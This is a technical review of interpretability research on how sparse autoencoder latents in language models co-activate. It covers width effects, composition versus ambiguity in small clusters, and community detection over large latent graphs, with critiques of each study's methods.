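Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow SAE has no room for a "red circle" latent, and propose testing this by checking whether apparently compositional clusters become less common in larger SAEs. A decline would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a model that represents red and circle separately, because the sparsity penalty favours a combined latent whenever the dictionary has room for one. A decline would therefore show that co-activation depends on width, but not whether the narrow or the wide dictionary better matches the model.

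Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such replacement. He studies an ideal dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with no restrictions on the encoder. For any two latents in this dictionary, the negative of the cosine between their decoder directions must lie within the range of values that

(f₂ − μ₂) / μ₂

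takes while latent 1 is silent. Here f₂ is latent 2's strength and μ₂ is its average strength.

Suppose latent 1 stands for "animal" and latent 2 for "dog", and the dog latent fires only when the animal latent does. Whenever the animal latent is inactive, f₂ is zero and the expression equals −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two latents must point in the same direction. Two latents with different directions therefore cannot be perfectly nested in an optimal dictionary, even if the model represents both concepts separately. Dorrell uses this condition to explain splitting and absorption.

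Dorrell also considers extremely wide dictionaries, where the categories become so fine that every direction in the data has its own latent and each token needs only one. This is mathematically guaranteed when there are at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N data points, or about two trillion latents for two million tokens. Real SAEs are far narrower, and the number of active latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries levelled off at around 30 instead of falling towards one.

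That plateau is compatible with replacement. Swapping two latents for one should lower the number of active latents (L0), but wider dictionaries also represent information that narrow ones leave out, and the latents for that information could offset the fall. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests whether wider dictionaries add information by moving latents between SAEs of different widths and measuring the change in reconstruction. Some latents in the larger SAEs were finer versions of latents in the smaller ones, and others captured new information.

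Bloom trained the GPT-2 SAEs with the same L1 coefficient and 300 million training tokens at every width. In the training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, the final reconstruction error fell by 60% from 768 to 49,152 latents, while the sum of activation strengths fell by 10%. Combined latents would lower that sum, as they did in the toy models, but so would directions that fit the data better. No comparison isolates width completely, because holding both L0 and reconstruction error constant as width varies would require changing something else, such as the training method.

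Decoder directions provide more specific evidence of replacement. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one. The second SAE split the direction of an "Einstein" latent into parts for "scientist", "German" and "famous person". On text about Einstein, one latent can therefore fire where a narrower dictionary might activate several. A co-activation graph of the wide dictionary would miss this combination, although its parts can still be recovered from the decoder. This split does not prove that the language model itself builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

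The other explanations for co-firing predict different trends. Clarke and colleagues expect that clusters due to ambiguity could grow with width, as the dictionary gains separate latents for more meanings of a word. These clusters could also shrink if a very wide dictionary had a dedicated latent for each ambiguous combination, but that would make it harder to represent how much weight the model gives each meaning. Links due to correlations in the corpus should keep their observed-to-expected ratio if splitting is unrelated to the correlation, as in the shape and circle example. An average over all clusters mixes these trends, and Clarke and colleagues did not measure them separately.

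### Changing the training method at a fixed width

Levinson avoids the problem of comparing widths by changing only the training objective. Levinson trained two SAEs on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, each with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64. One was an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The other had an added penalty meant to discourage latents that blend several concepts. A small second SAE was trained alongside it to reconstruct its decoder directions from shared parts, and the penalty applied whenever this reconstruction was easy.

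Levinson measured phi for about 209 million pairs of latents over 35 million tokens and averaged the absolute values. The average was 0.00227 for the ordinary SAE and 7.5% lower for the penalised one. Values this small can still reflect a large departure from chance. For two equally rare latents, phi is roughly the share of their firings that coincide minus the share expected by chance, and both shares are tiny for most pairs. Two latents that each fire on 64 in 20,480 tokens have a phi of 0.0023 if they fire together about 70% more often than chance, and −0.0031 if they never fire together. Because phi depends on the firing rate, its average is not comparable between dictionaries with different widths or L0 values.

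The 7.5% reduction may also overstate the effect. Four other ordinary SAEs had an average of about 0.00215, with a variation of only 0.00001 between runs. The penalised SAE's average was only about 2% below theirs. Levinson reports an extremely small p-value for the original difference, but pairs that share a latent are not independent observations, so the test exaggerates the certainty.

The penalty also raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. When a language model used the latents' labels to recognise real examples of their activity, it scored 7.6% higher on average with the penalised SAE, though scores improved for only 51.6% of latents. The strongest penalty increased average phi instead of lowering it. On Gemma 2 9B, where the SAEs had not finished training and the co-occurrence sample was only five million tokens, the effects on phi were small and mixed.

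Lower co-activation does not always mean that concepts are better separated. If a penalty replaced a "red circle" latent with "red" and "circle" latents, the two new latents would fire together on every red circle. Levinson acknowledges that splitting a blended latent could raise or lower co-occurrence, but expects the average to fall because most pairs are only weakly associated.

BatchTopK complicates counting co-activations because whether a latent fires on a token during training depends on the rest of the batch. Levinson therefore set a fixed threshold for each latent before counting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead uses one threshold for all latents after training. The two rules can produce different co-activation graphs from the same SAE.

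### Measures for comparing SAE designs

Costa and Tolooshams propose a measure that combines co-activation with decoder geometry. For latents i and j, Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define effective interference as

I = ρπM,

where ρ is the cosine between the decoder directions, π is the share of inputs on which both latents fire, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. A pair that often fires together weakly can have the same score as one that rarely fires together but does so strongly, so they also report the three factors separately.

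The total interaction for a whole dictionary is the sum of the interactions between all pairs, divided by the average squared length of the reconstruction. Because this is a sum over pairs, it does not automatically fall with the square of width as the average co-occurrence rate does. Positive and negative interactions are kept separate because they could otherwise cancel.

Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to several types of SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the more constrained designs, the directions of latents that fired together overlapped less, though other directions could still overlap. Designs with constants or separate encoder and decoder directions allowed more overlap between latents that fired together. The relation between decoder angles and co-activation therefore depends on the SAE architecture, even for the same language model.

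*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) studies an SAE based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned directions as long as they do not fire on the same input. To compare SAEs, the paper calculates the effective rank of the strength-weighted co-activation matrix:

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ log λ),

where the λ values are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1. If 1,000 latents always fire together in the same proportions, the effective rank is 1. If they are equally active but never fire together, it is 1,000. A high value can therefore reflect many different combinations or no co-activation at all, so it needs to be read alongside the number of active latents.

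Researchers could use Matryoshka SAEs to better test whether wide dictionaries hide compositions. Matryoshka training encourages the first latents to represent general concepts, so these latents are more likely to remain as the dictionary grows. Researchers could train Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs with the same width and L0, then check whether clusters that disappeared from the wide ordinary SAE reappear in the Matryoshka SAE. If a cluster did reappear, its disappearance would be due to the training objective and not to a lack of separate parts in the activations.

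## Small clusters examined one by one

To learn what a cluster represents, researchers have to read the text on which its latents fire. Clarke and colleagues did this for a selection of clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and interpreted many of the clearest cases as either composition, where the latents represent parts of one meaning, or ambiguity, where they represent competing meanings of one token. Both can produce the same pattern of activation strengths, so the choice between them depends heavily on how the researchers label the text.

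### Drawing a map of a cluster

Clarke and colleagues search a corpus for tokens that activate a cluster and record how strongly each of its latents activates, ignoring the rest of the dictionary. A cluster of five latents gives five numbers per token, which is too many to plot directly, so the researchers use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts each latent's average activation and finds the direction along which the tokens vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers then plot the tokens along two components and label regions of the plot by reading the text found there.

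Take two latents, for "some of" and "all of", with these invented strengths:

| Phrase | "Some of" latent | "All of" latent | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| some of | 4 | 0 | −2.8 |
| many of | 3 | 1 | −1.4 |
| almost all of | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| all of | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |

Both latents have an average strength of 2. All the variation lies along the direction in which one latent rises as the other falls, so a single principal component puts the four phrases in order. A third latent with the same strength on every phrase would not change the map, because PCA captures only variation.

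If one latent's activation falls as another's rises, tokens will form an ordered line between the two, whatever the latents represent. A token halfway along the line must activate both about equally. The map is evidence about meaning only if the text at the halfway point also has an intermediate meaning, which is best judged by someone who has not seen the activation strengths.

The map also treats latents as axes at right angles to each other, even if their decoder directions are similar. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, avoid this by mapping the vectors that a group of latents adds to the reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues compared several kinds of map for days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. The most faithful projected the model's own activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions. Maps based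 on raw strengths, which Clarke and colleagues use, were less faithful.

Another limitation is that the examples were selected, so they show that interpretable clusters exist but not how common they are. In Gemma, Clarke and colleagues searched maps of clusters with five to seven latents, from four layers, for cases they could interpret. They call the search non-exhaustive and do not report how many maps showed no pattern. They also found Gemma's clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's.

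Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups by decoder direction, then used statistics to look for groups whose activations could not be split into two independent coordinates, or into parts that never occur together. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers could not tell whether the other high-scoring groups were meaningless or just hard to interpret.

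The same statistics could help identify combinations of separate concepts. If colour and shape varied independently, a map of coloured shapes would split into a colour coordinate and a shape coordinate. A map that cannot be split is more likely to show a single concept with several dimensions.

### Words for quantities

The most detailed example of composition is a cluster at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "of" after a quantity. Clarke and colleagues describe four latents. One, the hub, fires in every case, and the other three modify it:

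| Latents active with the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| None | one of |
| "One of n" | one of five |
| "Some of" | some of |
| "All of" | all of |
| "One of n" and "all of" | both of, each of |
| "Some of" and "all of" | most of |

The phrase tends to express a smaller quantity, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent activates more strongly than the "all of" latent, and a larger one, such as "almost all of", when the "all of" latent is stronger. Clarke and colleagues argue that a reader could predict these combinations from the labels of the separate latents.

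A red circle is both red and a circle, but "most of the lights" does not mean "some of the lights" plus "all of the lights". Combining the two latents makes sense only if they mark the ends of a scale. The cluster may therefore represent one continuous quantity instead of building a concept from separate parts.

The hub's label is also doubtful. Clarke and colleagues label it "strictly 'one of'", but it also fires on "some of" and "all of". It may instead be a general latent for quantities, with "one of" as the default when no modifier is active. If so, the label is misleading on its own, which is the problem co-activation is supposed to reveal.

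Clarke and colleagues sorted the phrases with a program that searched each token's context for fixed strings. It put "many of", "most of", "almost all of" and "nearly all of" in one category, and "both of", "each of", "either of" and "neither of" in another. But "neither of" means none, so if it activates the same latents as "both of", those latents may mark statements about every member of a group, whatever the quantity. The researchers acknowledge that their distinction between "one of" and "one of n" is unclear, partly because the total can appear far from the word "of".

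A similar cluster appears at layer 18, and another in the sparser layer 12 SAE mentioned earlier, where the categories are more distinct. So the scale is probably real in some form, but how the latents divide it depends on the SAE.

A better test would use phrases left out of the original analysis, in otherwise identical sentences. If the latents form a scale from "some" to "all", researchers should be able to predict how strongly the latents activate relative to each other on "half of" and "three quarters of" before measuring it. "None of" would be a useful control, because no mixture of "some" and "all" should produce it.

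### Days, months and missing spaces

GPT-2 has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a leading space. At layer 0, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster with one latent for each day of the week and a hub latent linked to all seven. When a day's token has a leading space, only that day's latent fires strongly, but without the space, the day's latent and the hub fire about equally strongly.

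The hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, because "Tuesday" tokens activate it most. Its role becomes clear only in comparison with the other latents. The map shows the days as a ring in calendar order, and the tokens without a space form a separate ring inside the outermost one.

This is better evidence for composition than the quantity cluster is, because the same modifier combines with seven different days. The day and the missing space are also separate properties of the token. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for other pairs of forms, such as "-ise" and "-ize", "-ist" and "-ism", and "German" and "Germans".

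However, this composition is already present in GPT-2's stored token vectors, because the layer 0 SAE reads activations before the first layer runs, when each vector depends only on the token and its position. The cluster shows that GPT-2 stores related tokens in a regular way, but not that it combines "Monday" with "no space" as it runs.

The hub is also less general than a latent for missing spaces, since the months have their own hub with the same role. If GPT-2 represents a missing space in one consistent way, subtracting the vector for " Monday" from the vector for "Monday" should give nearly the same result as subtracting the vector for " October" from the vector for "October". The two hubs would then be a case of feature splitting. Testing this requires only the stored token vectors.

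The month cluster has no latent for May. The dictionary contains one, but it has no strong links to the other month latents. "May" is also a common verb, which might make its vector less like those of the other months.

Bhalla and colleagues may have found a clearer case of reusable parts in Llama 3.1 8B. In most of the SAEs they trained, some latents responded to the last digit of a year, firing on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. A latent for the digit 4 could contribute to both 1954 and 1984. A useful test would be to label the latents using some of the years and check whether the labels predict which latents fire on the rest.

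### Positions in a web address and the missing "one"

A cluster of five latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small fires on the random-looking characters at the end of shortened web addresses, such as "e2zNEIdX". Four of the latents are active at different distances from the last slash, and the fifth mainly detects lower-case letters. The map roughly arranges the characters by position.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the latents encode position compositionally, because five latents separate about ten positions. They propose comparing how accurately classifiers can recover the position from the latents and from the full activations. They also suggest that a wider SAE might use one latent per position.

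High accuracy would not prove composition, however, because one latent whose strength rose steadily along the string could encode ten positions on its own. The latents may also track how many characters remain rather than how many have passed, since the strings are all about ten characters long. Testing strings of other lengths would distinguish these two possibilities.

The cluster for number words at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B responds to the words "two" to "ten", but not to "one" or to digits. The activation strengths of two of its latents follow the size of the number.

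To find out why the cluster lacked a latent for "one", Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words from "one" to "ten". Of all the latents in the dictionary, the "one" latent had the decoder direction closest to the probe's. But it rarely fired with the other number latents, so the clustering method had not left it out by mistake. The researchers suspect a link to absorption. "One" also has uses that the other number words lack, as in "no one", which could make its latent fire differently. Either way, a cluster can omit an obvious member of a concept even when the dictionary has a latent for it.

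In a cluster for "first", "second", "third" and so on, three latents seem to represent "first" when researchers look only at the examples that activate them most strongly. When Clarke and colleagues used prompts with equal numbers of each word, only one of the three responded most strongly to "first", while the other two responded about equally to all of the words. This control is easy to run and would be useful for the other clusters too.

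### "How" and the apostrophe

The main example of ambiguity is a cluster of five latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 small that responds to "how". Some mark degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", some mark manner, as in "how to secure the facility", and one marks questions, as in "How did you guys meet?" Several latents fire at once on uses that fall between these, such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture may represent the model's uncertainty.

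GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "how" it has no information about the words that follow or the question mark. The criterion for ambiguity should therefore be whether the preceding words leave the meaning open, not whether the full sentence does.

The labels also overlap. The examples of questions include "How bad is his rampage", which also asks about degree. If the question and degree latents both fired there, they could represent two properties of the sentence, which would be composition rather than ambiguity.

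If the latents represent uncertainty, their relative strengths should follow the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to each kind of next word. "Did" suggests a question, "to" suggests manner, and "difficult" suggests degree. Researchers could also test this by taking contexts that leave the meaning open and adding a few preceding words that settle it. One latent should then become stronger and the others weaker.

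A cluster at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B responds to possessive apostrophes. Clarke and colleagues interpret its three main latents as marking possession by things ("the lattice's threshold"), by specific people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and by people in general ("the sellers' promise"). Between the corners of the map, one latent weakens roughly linearly as another strengthens, which they take as a sign of ambiguity. But a token's position on the map comes from these same strengths, so tokens chosen along a line between two corners will show this trade-off whether or not they are ambiguous.

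The latents may partly track spelling, a simpler explanation that also fits the listed examples. All eight examples for people in general end in a bare apostrophe, as in "plaintiffs'", though two of them are the surnames Jones and Majors. All seven examples for specific people have an "s" after the apostrophe, though they include "Owner's Manuals" and "Buyer's Premium", which do not name anyone. Comparing "the seller's promise" with "the sellers' promise", and "Jones's" with "Jones'", would separate the effect of spelling from that of the kind of possessor.

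### Can the shape of the graph tell them apart?

In a later discussion, the researchers suggested that composition and ambiguity produce different graphs. Composition often seemed to produce a hub with spokes, where one latent had strong links to all the others, which had few links to each other. Ambiguity usually produced a graph in which nearly every latent was linked to every other. The quantity clusters fit this pattern, since the one at layer 18 looked both less compositional and less like a hub with spokes than the one at layer 12.

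The web address cluster seems to encode position compositionally but has no hub, which the researchers noted as a counterexample. There is also no strong reason to expect a hub, since a red latent and a circle latent could each combine with many others without any single latent being active in every case.

A hub can also form when a general latent fires on every token in a cluster, because it then links to all the specific latents, whether those are separate parts or just subcategories. Similarly, in the toy models of partial absorption, a weakened "animal" latent fired alongside the "dog" latent.

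A cluster's shape also depends on the cut-off. Suppose a hub latent fires on 900 tokens, three other latents each fire on 300 of those, and each pair of those three shares 60 tokens. The hub's Jaccard score with each of the others is 0.33, and the others score 0.11 with one another. A cut-off of 0.1 links every pair of latents, while a cut-off of 0.2 keeps only the hub's links to the other three. Clarke and colleagues set the cut-off by the size of the largest cluster in the dictionary, so unrelated latents could change the shape of a small cluster. Comparing the full set of scores would be more reliable than comparing the drawn graphs.

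Nobody yet knows how well graph shape classifies clusters, because the clusters have no independent labels. The idea that it might work comes from a few examples that the same researchers had already interpreted.

### An orderly ring that the model may not use

The ring of weekdays is the most thoroughly tested of these patterns. Engels and colleagues found it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B before Clarke's study. PCA can produce such a ring from very little overlap between latents, so the ring alone doesn't show that the model could use it to count days.

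If seven equally common latents, one for each day of the week, always fired alone and at the same strength, the variation would be equal in every direction on the map, and PCA would be no more likely to place the days in calendar order than in any other. Suppose instead that each latent also fires at a tenth of its usual strength on the day before and the day after. The first two components then arrange the days in a ring in calendar order and account for about 44% of the variation. Real activations also differ in overall strength. The first component often captures this difference, so the ring appears in the second and third.

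GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a ring but apparently cannot use the ring for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and took the day each model ranked highest as its answer. GPT-2 got eight right, where guessing would give seven on average. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. When they moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle, Mistral and Llama changed their answers accordingly. But this would also happen if the models treated the seven places as separate labels.

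Later studies suggest that labels are closer to the truth. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has a circle at the given day's token across its layers. But at the last token of the prompt, no circle can be reliably detected until layers 22 to 25. The answer begins to emerge by layer 18, so the calculation at that layer does not seem to rely on the circle.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for activations that lie between the days. They took web text excerpts ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for every day. After they removed the shift that the preceding text caused in all seven versions, the activations formed seven separate groups. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy",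 moved it about as far as clock times did.

This is good evidence against reading the ring as a continuous scale of time, but weaker evidence about quantities or positions in a string. As Gupta and colleagues note, weekdays have only seven values, so they are more likely to form separate groups than a concept that varies continuously.

### Later tests of the two readings

Bolik and colleagues tested composition more systematically. In synthetic data with 70 known features, they compared the set of latents that fired for two features together with the union of the sets that fired for each feature alone. The two closely matched in sufficiently wide SAEs.

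They then built 200 series of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". For each series, they measured the share of the original latents that no longer fired at the noun:

share lost = (latents active for "shovel" but not for "yellow shovel") / (latents active for "shovel").

The share would be close to zero if the adjective's latents were just added to the noun's. Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between the small change in meaning and the change in the set of latents. They conclude that latents do not compose by simple addition outside idealised settings.

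Some of the loss could come from ambiguity. "Bat" alone could mean an animal or sports equipment, but "wooden bat" means the equipment, so a latent for the animal should stop firing. Absorption could also cause losses. Repeating the test with nouns that have only one common meaning would show how much of the loss remains without ambiguity. Bolik and colleagues separate latents whose scores fall to around zero from those whose scores become strongly negative, which suggests active suppression, as in the toy example where the dog feature switched off the animal latent.

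To test how the model represents ambiguity, Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly a prompt favoured one of two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Most activations stayed close to one day's direction but became weaker. If the model represented uncertainty by mixing the days, evenly balanced prompts should have given activations between the two. At an even split, the activations' average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than in prompts that named one day with certainty.

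Uncertainty may therefore appear as one latent firing weakly instead of two latents firing together. However, the study measured activations, not latents, and a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday is not really ambiguous, so the senses of "how" could behave differently.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) is the closest test of whether mixtures of latents carry information. Levinson grouped latents from Gemma 2 9B by decoder direction rather than co-activation, and looked for groups whose combined output formed a triangle or a tetrahedron. Each corner could stand for one interpretation of the text, such as first-person or third-person speech. Points inside would be mixtures of these interpretations, described by a weight for each corner, with the weights adding up to 1.

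Levinson then tested whether these weights predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single latent did. Five of the 13 groups passed, three on text near the corners and four on text in the interior, with two passing on both. None of the three random groups passed on either kind of text. This difference is weak evidence, because five groups picked by chance from all 16 would include none of the random ones about 29% of the time.

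The comparison also favours the weights because they combine information from several latents. Several separate detectors could together predict the next token better than any one of them, even if they don't represent a mixture. Levinson acknowledges this possibility for the group with the strongest result, whose corners had no consistent interpretation. A fairer test would compare the weights with a model that uses all the latents in the group as separate predictors. Running this test on the "how" cluster, with contexts chosen in advance for their ambiguity, would provide direct evidence on the interpretation that Clarke and colleagues propose.

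## Communities in graphs of thousands of latents

Clarke and colleagues limited their clusters to 200 latents and left most latents out. Other researchers divide a whole dictionary, so that nearly every latent belongs to a community, often with hundreds or thousands of members. Nobody can read the text that activates every member, so these studies compare the communities with something else, such as decoder directions, document types or known biology. The communities are far from random, but the topics of the corpus can explain most of them.

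### Building the graph

Community detection starts from an affinity matrix, which holds an association score for every pair of latents. Most studies then prune the weak scores, each with a different rule. Kendiukhov keeps every pair whose PMI passes a permutation test. In the first layer of one model, this leaves 446,324 edges among 4,608 latents, or about 4% of all pairs. Winnicki and colleagues keep each latent's strongest neighbours, so even a latent with only weak associations has some edges. *Anatomy of Post-Training* keeps the top 1% of pairs in the whole dictionary, which can leave many latents with no edges. Li and colleagues skip pruning and cluster the full matrix.

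Suppose, for example, that a small graph has six latents. Three respond to computer code (brackets, indentation and line numbers) and three to legal text (section numbers, statutes and courts). Each latent has an edge to the other two in its group, and one more edge joins the line-number latent to the section-number latent. All seven edges have a weight of 1.

### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering turns the graph into a set of points, then groups the points:

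1. Add up each latent's edge weights to get its degree, which is 3 for line numbers and section numbers and 2 for the others.
2. Compute the Laplacian matrix L = D − S, where S is the affinity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Ignore the very first, which gives every latent in a connected graph the same value.
4. Use the next eigenvectors as coordinates. In the example, the next one gives the code latents the values 1, 1 and 0.56, and the legal latents −0.56, −1 and −1.
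5. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

This works because, for any list of coordinates v,

vᵀLv = Σ S_ij (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over every pair once. A small eigenvalue therefore means that strongly linked latents have similar coordinates. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) describes the result as an embedding in which ordinary clustering algorithms succeed. Common software also rescales L by the degrees, so that latents with many edges do not dominate.

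Researchers have to choose K, the number of groups, in advance. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which groups a model's layers to compress it, can derive K from the desired compression. Nothing similar determines how many communities a dictionary should have.

### The Leiden algorithm and its resolution

The Leiden algorithm chooses the number of communities itself. It searches for a division with high modularity, which compares the edge weight inside each community with the weight expected if edges were placed at random among latents with the same degrees:

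Q = Σ [e/m − γ(d/2m)²].

The sum runs over communities. For each one, e is the edge weight inside it and d is the sum of its members' degrees, while m is the total edge weight of the graph. The resolution γ sets how heavily the expected weight counts. The search has four steps:

1. Put every latent in its own community.
2. Move latents one at a time into whichever neighbouring community raises Q most, until no move helps.
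3. Check each community for poorly connected parts and split it into well-connected subgroups. Louvain, the older algorithm that Bhalla and colleagues used, lacks this step.
4. Treat each subgroup as a single node and repeat until nothing changes.

With γ = 1, dividing the latents into code and law gives a modularity of 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or 0.36, while putting all six in a single community gives zero. Below γ = 0.29, the single community scores higher, and above about 2.3, the trios break up. *Return to basics* (2020), which clusters scientific papers, uses γ to control the number of clusters.

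Real graphs are less clear-cut than two trios. *ISBC* (2026) grouped the bits of short binary codes that represent text documents, and found that community boundaries depended on the resolution. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compared several community-detection methods, including Leiden at two resolutions, on the same graphs of correlated activations, and the methods gave different results. The number of communities also varies between studies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports 814, after dropping those with fewer than four latents, whereas Kendiukhov finds 6 to 12 per layer. The two studies differ in their models, dictionaries and pruning rules, so neither number is a count of the concepts in a model.

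Leiden and Louvain can also give different results between runs, because they visit the nodes in random order. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) ran Louvain 100 times on graphs of neurons and kept the division with the highest modularity. This improves the search, but to measure stability, researchers would also need to report how well the 100 divisions agreed. Spectral clustering and Leiden can both divide even a random graph into communities, so finding communities is not evidence of structure.

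### Lobes in Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues call their communities lobes, by analogy with the brain. They applied spectral clustering to an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, of which 41 are active on an average token. They counted co-occurrences in the 256-token blocks described earlier, which came from documents in the Pile.

When the researchers clustered the latents into two lobes, about half went into a lobe for code and mathematics and the rest into one for English text. With three lobes, the English lobe mainly divided into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model, recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text, and compared the results across the Pile's document types.

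The code-and-mathematics lobe appeared with all five association measures that the researchers compared. Jaccard and Dice rank pairs identically, so they are not independent checks, but simple matching, overlap and phi have different biases. The split therefore does not depend on any one measure.

The researchers then tested whether latents in the same lobe have similar decoder directions. They grouped the latents again by the cosine similarity between their directions and measured how well these groups matched the lobes, using adjusted mutual information, which averages zero for unrelated groupings. They also trained a logistic regression on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the other 20%. Lobes based on the phi coefficient scored highest on both tests.

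### What 954 standard deviations means

Li and colleagues compared each result for the phi lobes with a random baseline. The lobes' match with the direction-based groups was 954 standard deviations above their match when the groups' labels were shuffled. The regression's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above its accuracy with random decoder directions.

These numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how closely the lobes match the geometry. With 16,384 latents, shuffled labels produce almost the same score every time, so the standard deviation is tiny. If both groupings split the latents into equal halves, they would reach 954 standard deviations by agreeing on only about 64% of latents, where chance gives 50%. The mutual information would then be about 6% of its maximum.

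The baselines also rule out few explanations. They assume that lobes and directions are unrelated, so a link with any cause would contradict them. One possible cause is hedging. If no latent represents a general direction for "this is code", many code latents could each include part of it in their decoder directions, which would make those directions similar. Latents that fire in the same documents would then point in similar directions, even if the model never combined their concepts.

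Topic is the most likely reason for the lobes, because the 256-token window links latents that fire anywhere in the same passage of code. The latents in a lobe also do not all fire together. Each of the two lobes contains about 8,000 latents, so the 41 active on a typical token are at most about 0.5% of a lobe.

A stricter baseline would shuffle each latent's firings among blocks from the same document type. This would preserve how often each latent fires in code, chat or scientific papers, but destroy all other associations between latents. If clustering the shuffled data produced the same lobes, document type alone would be enough to explain them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms.

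A later study, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), groups latents by their activity over whole sentences in question-and-answer pairs. Its groups performed better on held-out datasets than a baseline built from individual neurons. Such groups can be useful summaries of a model's activity even if they only track topics.

### Families of scientific topics

O'Neill and colleagues look for much smaller groups, each with one general parent latent and several specific children. They trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, and included only latents whose labels predicted their activity well. They built the tree of strongest links described earlier, then removed the parents and rebuilt it to find smaller families inside the larger ones. They did this for three rounds and discarded near-duplicates.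 The median family had between five and seven latents, depending on the dictionary.

The table extends the earlier comparison of parent-child and child-child co-occurrence to all six dictionaries. Its block-strength ratios compare co-occurrence within families to co-occurrence between them, first by counts and then by activation strengths.

| Abstracts | Active latents (k) | Width | Parent-child ratio | Block strength, counts | Block strength, activations |
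|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 16 | 3,072 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Astronomy | 32 | 6,144 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 5.87 |
| Astronomy | 64 | 9,216 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 3.05 |
| Machine learning | 16 | 3,072 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 0.89 |
| Machine learning | 32 | 6,144 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 1.07 |
| Machine learning | 64 | 9,216 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 2.57 |

In astronomy, the high parent-child ratios are consistent with a true hierarchy. In machine learning, the two smaller dictionaries have strong blocks when co-activations are only counted, but when activation strengths are included, there is no clear difference between the inside and outside of a family.

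The block ratios are hard to interpret without a baseline. O'Neill and colleagues built the families from pairs that often co-occur, then measured co-occurrence in the same data, so even families based on chance links would tend to have ratios above 1. Building the families on half the abstracts and measuring them on the other half would avoid this. The lower count ratios in the largest dictionaries may partly reflect their settings. The average latent in those dictionaries fires on 0.69% of abstracts, compared with 0.52% in the others, so latents that fired independently would co-occur about 78% more often.

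The researchers also used a language model to describe each family and predict which abstracts would activate it. Families with low scores seemed mostly spurious. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family with high scores.

PCA maps of some families showed separate lines of points, each made up of abstracts that activated only one member. This makes the children look more like alternatives within a broad subject than parts that combine into a larger concept. When a parent and child fire together, they may simply be combining a general meaning with a specific one, or the SAE may have split a subject into subtopics while keeping a latent for the whole.

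### Modules in models of gene activity

Kendiukhov applied the Leiden algorithm to SAEs for Geneformer, a model that reads a cell as a list of its genes ranked by activity. Each position in the data is one gene in one of 2,000 cells from a leukaemia cell line. At a resolution of 1, the algorithm found 141 modules across Geneformer's 18 layers, and the modules in each layer covered 96% to 99.5% of that layer's active latents.

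The modules had recognisable biological themes. The six modules in the first layer covered cell division and DNA replication, immune signalling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and cell structure and adhesion. The eight at layer 11 covered broader processes such as cell differentiation, movement and stress response. But when Kendiukhov mapped latents by their biological annotations alone, the small groups on the map only partly matched the modules.

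Some of this match is built into the method. Kendiukhov annotated each latent by comparing its 20 most strongly activating genes with databases of known gene groups. Two latents that respond to the same genes will tend to get similar annotations, and they will also fire at the same positions, which gives them a high PMI. Modules would therefore have biological themes even if Geneformer did not use the latents as a group.

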